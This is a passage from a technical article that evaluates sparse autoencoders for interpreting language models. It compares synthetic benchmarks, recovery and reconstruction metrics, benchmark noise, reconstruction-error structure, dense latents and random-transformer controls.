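5. Report the average over all features, or the share of features above a threshold such as 0.8.

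Conjecture's interim report scored its autoencoders this way. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge call the average the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) in their follow-up slides, *Minor sparse coding update*.

### What counts as a match

A similarity of 0.35 may sound like partial success. But with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to any given feature has a similarity of about 0.35 by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a formula for such chance levels. The squared similarity of two random directions follows a beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{d-1}{2}$. If $F_d$ is its cumulative distribution function, the best of $N$ random directions satisfies

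$$P(\text{best similarity} \le x) = F_d(x^2)^N$$

The formula ignores the sign of the similarity, which makes little difference here. They also offer a shortcut, $\sqrt{\ln N / d}$, but it is too low to use as a chance level. It gives 0.28 for this example. For their own benchmark of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it gives 0.11, compared with 0.15 from the full formula.

In 100 dimensions, the probability that any of the 10 million pairs of a true feature and a random direction reaches the threshold cosine similarity of 0.8 is below $10^{-15}$. In two dimensions, reaching the same threshold would not be evidence of recovery, because every direction in the plane has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one of five evenly spaced directions. The chance level must therefore be recalculated for each combination of $N$ and $d$.

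A match at 0.8 is still fairly loose. It allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees, so a latent that writes $0.8f_1 + 0.6f_2$, for two perpendicular features, would count as having recovered $f_1$. An equal mixture of the two would not count, since its similarity to each is 0.71.

One latent can also be the nearest match for two features, if the features overlap by at least 0.28. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by pairing features and latents one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. They call the average similarity of the pairs the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

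All of these measures compare only directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows why this isn't enough with a control that shuffles a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. The set of directions stays the same, so MMCS and MCC don't change, but each latent now fires for one feature and writes the direction of another.

With artificial data, we can also check whether each latent fires at the right times, because we know when each feature was active. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur when its matching feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both precision and recall are high.

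### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

Conjecture's early success came from data with twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this is too easy, since dictionaries for real models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. They planted 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and values around 1. They also set the autoencoders' number of latents to 3,200 and target L0 to 20, matching the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

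In the first experiment, every feature appeared in 0.625% of activations. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features at the 0.8 threshold. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, yet both had an explained variance of about 0.67.

A dictionary with almost none of the right directions can explain two thirds of the variance because it has so many directions in so few dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true features, the one nearest to a given activation has a similarity of about 0.35, so subtracting the right multiple of it removes about $0.35^2 \approx 12\%$ of the squared length. The same step can then be repeated with the direction nearest to what is left, and after 20 rounds about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ remains. By this rough estimate, such a search through a random dictionary could explain around 90% of the variance with the correct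 L0, so an explained variance of 0.67 is no evidence of recovery in this setting.

The TopK result shows that the activations contain enough information to identify the features, and that an autoencoder with a single encoding pass can find them. The first version of the paper treated the failures of BatchTopK and JumpReLU as a "fundamental limitation of current SAE approaches", which can't be true of sparse autoencoders in general. It isn't clear why TopK did so much better. The number of active features varied between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's flexible count should if anything have suited the data better than TopK's fixed one. I suspect the cause was a problem in training rather than the sparsity rule itself, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

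In the second experiment, the feature frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real models. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. TopK's recovery fell to 43%. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%), JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), and a Matryoshka autoencoder did about as badly, all at an explained variance of about 0.71. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

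Autoencoders miss rare features mainly because missing them raises the loss so little. With these frequencies, the rarest half of the features account for only 0.7% of all firings. An autoencoder that ignores all 1,600 of them loses less than 1% of the variance, and it can usually lower its loss more by using those latents to fit common features better. Rare features also provide few examples to learn from. One may appear only 3 times in a million training activations, each time mixed with about 20 other features.

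By the same arithmetic, if the recovered 9% of features are the most common ones, they account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Recovering 9% is terrible for someone who wants a complete list of features, but that figure understates how much of the activity on a typical input the dictionary gets right.

The 9% figure also became better known than the experiment justified. The first version of the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that "SAEs recover only 9% of true features" and did not mention TopK. The revised abstract limits the failure to three of four architectures. Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK had no such advantage when they compared it with random controls on a language model.

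### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Independent features are convenient but unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and adds two kinds of dependence between them.

The larger part is a hierarchy of 10,880 features, which the benchmark arranges in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of each parent can be active at once. A child's value also rises and falls with its parent's. The benchmark also adds a random pattern of weak correlations, which makes some features more likely to appear together. It draws a Gaussian number for each feature, with the numbers correlated across features, and activates the feature if its number exceeds a threshold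 set to give the intended frequency. These frequencies again have a long tail.

The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they assume that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the number of features in the model. They trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting.

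No type recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear classifier can therefore read these features almost perfectly from the activations, and the autoencoders' errors can't be put down to missing information. (The probes' accuracy was 0.9998, which mostly reflects how rarely the features are active. A probe that never fired would also have high accuracy.)

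The probes had an easier task because they were trained with the correct labels and had a separate threshold tuned for each feature, while the autoencoders had to discover which features existed. There were also four features for every latent, so training for reconstruction encouraged the autoencoders to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but argue that a good method should recover clean features even with a dictionary that is too small.

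The most instructive failure was the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which has no separate encoder. It picks the decoder direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, much like the search through random directions described above. It had the highest explained variance of the five types but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. We would expect this from the estimate for random directions, since the nearest wrong direction is closer in a smaller space. The result also gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' preference for a weak encoder, although their concern was slightly different. They worried that a stronger encoder would pick up real information that the model can't read, whereas the stronger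 search here fits interference between features.

Correlation had a similar but milder effect. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made features more strongly correlated, explained variance rose for most types and F1 fell slightly.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types on the same benchmark, with these results:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
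|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK is again the best by a wide margin, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison didn't include it. Matryoshka comes last here, although it came first in theirs. The two groups trained their autoencoders differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the Matryoshka training loss to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire. The measures also differ. MMCS averages over the true features, whereas MCC averages only over matched pairs, so with 4,096 latents it leaves out the 12,288 unmatched features. Either difference could explain the conflicting Matryoshka results. Until someone resolves this, I wouldn't choose an architecture based on either ranking.

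Every type recovered the features better at k = 100 than at k = 20, even though the true number of active features, about 34, is much closer to 20. This is also odd because the simple examples in the previous section suggested that a loose sparsity limit can lead to wrong solutions.

### How crowded the space is

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their planted features are independent but argue that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty". That is doubtful, because difficulty also depends on how crowded the space is.

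Suppose $K$ features are active, each with value 1, and an encoder reads an absent feature along its true direction. Each active feature contributes a random overlap of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the total interference has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{K/d}$$

With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.45. A reading of 1 is then only about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, and roughly 1.3% of absent features exceed it. There are almost 3,200 absent features, so about 40 of them read above 1 on a typical activation, along with about 10 of the 20 that are present. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.21, and only about one activation in 60 has any absent feature reading above 1. Its dependencies are more realistic, but it is a much easier problem in terms of interference.

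Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. The estimate covers only how close the directions are. Interference also depends on $K$, which nobody knows for a language model.

### Networks with partly known contents

Artificial activations can't show whether a trained network stores anything as a sparse sum of directions. Some researchers therefore train a network on a task whose relevant variables they can compute, or look for known distinctions in an ordinary language model.

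A model trained on lists of chess moves is never given the board position, but researchers can work it out after each move. They therefore know whether a statement such as "there is a knight on F3" is true at any point in the game, and can check whether a latent fires exactly when it is true. Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed scoring dictionaries this way in 2024, using models trained on chess and Othello.

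These tests supply the values of the variables but not their directions, so they can measure precision and recall but not cosine similarity. The model also may not represent the variables in the form people chose. Work on an Othello model found that it represents squares as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, more readily than as black and white. A dictionary scored on black and white squares would do badly even if it had recovered the model's features perfectly. A linear probe can help explain a low score. If the probe can read a variable that no latent tracks, the dictionary has missed information available in the activations. If the probe fails too, the variable may be a poor choice.

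Formal languages, whose strings follow exact rules, offer similar control. In a language of nested brackets, for example, the nesting depth at each position is known. In 2025, Abhinav Menon and colleagues tested autoencoders on models trained on such languages. Korznikov and colleagues cite the work as evidence that latents don't always represent what a model computes. A latent can correlate closely with nesting depth while the model uses something else to choose the next bracket.

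In 2025, Gouki Minegishi and colleagues tested dictionaries on words with several meanings. If a model distinguishes a river bank from a bank that lends money, a good dictionary should use different latents for the two. This test has the advantage of working on ordinary language models, but it covers only one kind of distinction. If a dictionary fails the test in an early layer, the model may not yet have used the context to separate the meanings.

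### From planted features to a language model

The constructed examples in the previous section showed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. The BatchTopK result shows that training can produce the same failure, even with the correct L0. This is a counterexample whether or not the test setup resembles a language model, so claims of recovery in a real model need evidence beyond good reconstruction.

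It is harder to say whether the same autoencoders also fail on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, arguing that a method that fails when the linear hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is persuasive only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other ways, and Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment may well be harder. Their BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders missed nearly all features that appeared in 0.625% of activations, yet Bricken and colleagues found a convincing latent for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of tokens. We don't know how closely that latent's direction matches a true feature, but it fired specifically enough to suggest that rare features aren't always lost.

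Korznikov and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions, and trained autoencoders on it with L0 between 80 and 320. If the true number of active features were in that range, the typical interference would be roughly 0.19 to 0.37. The lower end is close to SynthSAEBench, and the upper end is closer to the crowded 100-dimensional space. But L0 is a setting of the autoencoder, so we can't tell from this which of the two Gemma resembles.

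Success on planted data supports the claim that this training procedure finds most of the directions if a model's activations are sparse sums with roughly these frequencies, overlaps and dependencies. It gives no evidence that a real model's activations meet those conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly they depend on each other, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to plant.

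There is some indirect evidence that the benchmark is realistic, since it reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders score well on probing but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit autoencoders do the reverse, and supervised probes outperform autoencoders. This makes the benchmark more credible as a place to develop methods. It doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and "not in the representation hypothesis". The experiment shows that the autoencoders would fall short even if the hypothesis were true, but the hypothesis could still be false.

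A researcher with a dictionary for a real model can make the conditional claim more useful by planting features that match what is measurable: the same number of dimensions, a similar L0, and a similar spread of firing frequencies. The researcher then needs to vary the unknown quantities, such as the number of features and the strength of their correlations, over a wide range. If recovery stays high throughout, the dictionary deserves more trust than its explained variance alone justifies. If recovery drops sharply for features below some frequency, the absence of a latent for a rare concept is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

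## Training a dictionary on a real model and scoring it

The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers can't count how many a dictionary has recovered. They have to choose the training settings without that count, then judge the result by substitute scores. Both steps limit which of the five claims a dictionary can support.

### Choosing the layer and the text

A dictionary describes only the layer that supplied its training data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues recorded the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, where they expected the model to have many features but not yet to specialise in predicting the next token. What a dictionary covers also depends on the site within the layer. A latent in the residual stream can show that information is available but not which layer computed it, while a dictionary for one MLP's output covers only what that MLP adds.

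If a dictionary for layer 12 has no latent for some variable, the model may still represent that variable at layer 20. Recent open releases reduce this problem by covering every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's dictionaries for all layers and sub-layers of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models.

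The training text also limits what a dictionary can recover. An autoencoder trained on web text learns whatever directions best reconstruct activations on web text, and a variable that matters only in medical notes may not get a latent. Excerpt length matters too, because a variable that the model builds up over several pages would never appear in short excerpts. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens at a time and acknowledged that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

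A chat model's additional training changes its activations, so a dictionary trained on the base model may reconstruct them less well. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each Gemma Scope 2 dictionary trained on a base model has a second version fine-tuned on the chat model. Most Qwen-Scope dictionaries were trained only on base models, so anyone applying them to a chat model should first check that they still reconstruct its activations.

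### Choosing the size, L0 and variant

Larger dictionaries reconstruct better and make finer distinctions. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary 500 times larger needs nearly 60 times as much text.

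Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents, which stop firing at some point in training. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that makes dead latents reconstruct part of the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. A dictionary's total size can therefore overstate how many working latents it has. Anthropic trained one in 2024 with 34 million latents, but only 12 million were alive. However, a latent is usually counted as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, so a good latent for something very rare could be counted as dead too.

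L0 is usually between 20 and 200. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries use 50 or 100, with 16 or 64 times as many latents as dimensions. No measurement on the model gives the right L0, and a wrong one can make latents mix features, so it is safer to train at several values and check which findings hold across them.

Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, which, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, helps detect more useful concepts. The case for this variant depends on which scores one trusts.

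### Scoring the reconstruction

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over held-out activations. Some researchers report the fraction on the right instead, under the name of normalised error.

Explained variance counts every unit of variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose 99% of an activation's variance lies in directions that later layers ignore, and the model uses the other 1% to predict which of two equally common tokens comes next. A dictionary that reproduces only the 99% has an explained variance of 0.99. But when its reconstruction replaces the activation, the model can only guess between the two tokens, and its loss rises from 0 to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as if the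 activation had been deleted.

The second standard score measures this damage directly. Researchers run the model on text, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and let the later layers continue from there. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, define the loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

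where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros.

This score is weak because its baseline, $H_0$, is the loss with the residual stream set to zero. That removes nearly all the model's information about the text, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, zeros raise it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. The loss recovered is $9.8/10 = 98\%$. If loss falls with training compute $C$ in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, which is close to what early scaling studies of language models found, getting from 2.2 down to 2.0 takes $(2.2/2.0)^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as much compute. So with 98% of the loss recovered, the model predicts text about as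 well as one trained with 15% of its compute.

The result for GPT-4 was very similar. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They argue that the compute figure is the more natural measure, and I agree, although it requires a scaling curve that outsiders often don't have. Without that curve, the best alternative is to report the three raw losses.

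The percentage also depends on where in the model the activations come from. Zeroing one MLP's output does much less harm than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the information bypasses the MLP. So the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for an MLP layer can't be compared with the 98.2% for GPT-4's residual stream.

### How far more latents help

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised error on GPT-4 as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$. For $k = 128$, it simplifies to roughly

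$$2.1\, n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

With 16 million latents, this gives 0.23, an explained variance of 77%. Ten times as many latents would cut the first term by about 40%, to 0.03, but would not change the second term. According to this fit, a dictionary with 128 active latents can't explain more than about 82% of the variance, however large it is.

The floor can't hold for an unlimited dictionary, but for dictionaries small enough to train, a formula with a floor fitted the data much better than one without. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse sums describe badly.

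### Scoring the latents

Three other scores look at latents individually or in small groups.

Automated interpretability tests whether a short description predicts when a latent fires. In SAEBench, a language model reads text on which the latent fires and writes a description. In a second call, the model uses the description to guess which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of them do, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct guesses, averaged over 1,000 latents.

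If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would score $10/14 \approx 0.71$. One Gemma 2 dictionary's average of 0.84 is only about 0.13 above that baseline. The test can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored highly on an earlier version of the test. Random passages seldom contain the word "stop", so they rarely show that the description is too broad.

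Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as French text, and looks for latents that match it. For each latent $i$, SAEBench computes the difference in average activation between texts with and without the concept:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{no concept}]$$

It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest differences and trains a linear classifier on only those. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new text. With $k = 1$, a high score means that one latent is nearly enough to detect the concept. The score can be high even if the latent also detects other things, because the classifier can set a threshold that ignores weak firings, and the test text covers only a few topics.

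RAVEL, an older test that SAEBench includes, edits the model. Starting from a prompt about Paris, a researcher swaps in some latent values recorded for Tokyo, decodes the result, and lets the model continue. If the dictionary separates a city's country from its language, some set of latents should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score is

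$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

where Cause is the rate at which the intended attribute changes and Isolation is the rate at which the others stay put. An optimiser chooses which latents to swap, using 7,000 training examples. RAVEL therefore shows that a suitable set of latents exists, which is weaker than showing that a latent with an obvious label does what its label suggests.

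### Where the scores disagree

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven variants, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on the same text in the same order. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, the original ReLU design recovered the least, and Matryoshka ranked fifth. At typical L0 values, however, Matryoshka had the best results on five of the suite's eight measures, including sparse probing and RAVEL. The ReLU design, at an L0 above 200, had the highest score of all for probing with a single latent.

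Changing a dictionary's size or L0 also improves some scores and worsens others. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved the loss recovered and automated interpretability for every variant, but most variants became worse at keeping concepts separate. A low L0 helped interpretability, while RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and decline to combine the measures into one number. This seems right, since any weighting would be arbitrary, but it also lets researchers nearly always find some measure on which the dictionary they favour scores best.

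Some of the disagreement is noise. David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by scoring the same Gemma 2 dictionary five times with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
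| Sparse probing, one latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |

The combined RAVEL score varies much less than the Cause score alone, so Isolation must fall when Cause rises. Presumably the optimiser reaches a slightly different trade-off between the two on each run.

Two of the measures that Matryoshka won did badly in the audit. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on, say, gender when it should judge profession. On artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed. Its scores got worse as training went on if more than a few latents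 were deleted. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. Without them, Matryoshka still leads on three, so the case for it is decent but weaker than the one SAEBench originally made.

Sparse probing performed best. On the artificial data, its scores rose with true recovery, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. But very high scores don't separate better dictionaries from worse ones, and a dictionary can score almost perfectly even when its directions match the true features only moderately well. With 16 latents per probe, almost every trained dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

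The suite is nearly useless for comparing small design changes. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders from three seeds each, and on many measures a different autoencoder scored best with each seed. Among the measures steady enough to compare, the rankings of these similar dictionaries were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08 between measures, compared with 0.44 for four very different dictionaries.

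### The structure of what is left out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a dictionary's errors are partly predictable, rather than the noise expected if the dictionary were merely imprecise. They used a linear map $B$ to predict the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$, testing open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

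A missing feature would produce this kind of error. If the dictionary lacks a direction $f$ that is perpendicular to all the others, the error contains $f$ multiplied by the feature's value, which equals $f f^{T} x$, a linear function of $x$. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, since a reconstruction that is 10% too short has an error of $0.1x$. But if shrinkage were the cause, the predicted error would point the same way as $x$, with a cosine similarity of 1, and the measured similarity was around 0.5.

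What remains after adding the linear prediction is the nonlinear error:

$$1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance of $x$ that the sum explains. In the middle layers, this stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear part. They also had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, which fits the floor that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4.

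One possible cause of the nonlinear error is that the encoder misses active features. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping each dictionary fixed and replacing the encoder with a search that selects latents step by step. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. The weak encoder is therefore not the main cause, at least not directly. It could still have led the dictionary to learn worse directions during training, which a test with a fixed dictionary can't detect.

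It is less clear that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. A new autoencoder left 54% of the variance unexplained when trained on the linear part and 59% when trained on the nonlinear part, a small difference. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the error includes information that later layers use.

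Some of the linear error comes from the choice of training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on clinical text with Google DeepMind's general ones for Gemma-2-9B. On clinical text, the specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The general dictionaries had apparently left out directions that an autoencoder can learn from suitable training text.

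### Latents that are active much of the time

The method assumes that features are rare, but some latents in the dictionary fire on 10 to 50% of all tokens. These latents also distort L0, which is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. A hundred of them add at least 10 to L0, so at a given L0, fewer other latents can fire per token on average.

Dense latents could be a side effect of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. Few dense latents appeared. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones appeared again. So something in the activations produces them.

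Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair represents one variable that can be positive or negative, so counting the pair as two features would be a mistake.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Of those they explained, some track how far the token is from the start of the text, and others raise the probability of words beginning with a particular letter. One helps control how confident the model is. Removing its direction changed the spread of the model's predictions, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations before the output. This latent lies mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, so its role would be easy to miss.

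Other dense latents seem to change their meaning with the context. In one document, a pair of latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers pushed the model along the direction of such a latent, its text moved towards the topic the latent had marked in the same document. When they compared the text with examples from other documents, most of the results were unclear. A single description can't capture a latent like this, so automated interpretability would give it a low score.

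Even when the dense subspace is real, the latents that span it may not match the model's variables. If several variables are active most of the time, sparsity does little to distinguish their directions from rotated versions, as in the earlier example of a plane. Some training methods penalise dense latents until they disappear, which makes the dictionary look tidier but may discard real information.

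### What the scores can establish

High explained variance at a low L0 is evidence that the dictionary compresses the model's activations, but only for the layer and kind of text tested. Other methods need to be compared at the same L0, since PCA with all its components reconstructs the activations perfectly but uses every dimension on every token. High loss recovered is evidence that the reconstruction also keeps much of what later layers need, provided the model's raw loss with the reconstruction is close to its original loss.

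Each score evaluates one dictionary at a time, so none tests whether that dictionary is unique. A probing or interpretability score can show that a latent tracks a recognisable property of the text. That is part of the evidence that the model represents the property, but it might also be readable from the activations of an untrained model.

RAVEL gives some evidence that a model uses the features a dictionary recovers, but only for the attributes it edits and the latents its optimiser selects. In SAEBench, those attributes include a city's language and a Nobel laureate's field. Success in editing them is little evidence about the other latents in a dictionary of 65,000.

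Dictionaries score worst on completeness. When the reconstruction from one of the largest dictionaries ever trained replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. In the open models, part of the reconstruction error remained no matter how many latents the dictionary had.

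## Comparing the dictionary with random controls

A probing accuracy of 0.72 is much less impressive if a dictionary with no learned structure scores 0.69 than if it scores 0.50. Researchers have measured this baseline in two ways.

One random control is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. If the score barely changes, it can't be evidence of anything the trained model learned. The other control is to keep the trained model but fix part of the autoencoder at random values. The score can't be evidence that training the autoencoder found the right values for that part if random values score nearly as well.

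A dictionary can pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, a dictionary with one latent for each common word and no others might easily beat a random dictionary. But an autoencoder trained on a random transformer could find the same latents, because the words are in the text whether or not the model has learned anything.

### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the first kind of comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In January 2026 they revised the paper and narrowed its title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

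They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents. Each autoencoder saw 100 million tokens. They compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a copy with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the trained output matrix
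- the model's own starting weights, from before any training
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token never has the same vector twice

The noise control is a check on the scores themselves, since latents for pure noise should be impossible to describe.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each dictionary. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether its latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

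The random transformers scored much closer to the trained one than to the noise control, and the same was broadly true of explained variance. Heap and colleagues found similar results when they trained on a billion tokens, which they tried on two models, and when they used expansion factors from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M.

Random copies that matched the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the starting weights did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. Researchers who compare the trained model only with its starting weights could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for a difference in what the model has learned.

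A random transformer doesn't work as a control for every score. Loss recovered, for example, is meaningless for a random transformer because the model's predictions are poor with or without the autoencoder.

### Why random transformers have readable latents

A random transformer still gives each token a fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the dictionary for Pythia-410M has 65,536 latents, enough for one per token.

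Many latents from random transformers seem to respond to a particular token regardless of its meaning. In Pythia-6.9B with its starting weights, one latent fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another fires on "Fest". Such latents are easy to describe, even though the model has not learned what the words mean.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for why activations in a random network would look like sparse sums at all. The first is that the input is already in superposition and the network preserves it. Suppose the inputs are sparse sums plus a little noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

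$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The codes $z$ stay the same, while the dictionary changes from $D$ to $WD$. A large random matrix also roughly preserves angles, so nearly perpendicular directions stay nearly perpendicular. The equation no longer holds exactly once the network applies a ReLU, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the pattern remained after applying a random MLP.

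The second explanation is that random networks create the pattern themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both these and Gaussian noise through a random MLP. Before the MLP, an autoencoder could represent the artificial activations with a much sparser code than the noise, at the same explained variance. After the MLP, the difference was small, which suggests that a random MLP makes its output fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after a random MLP.

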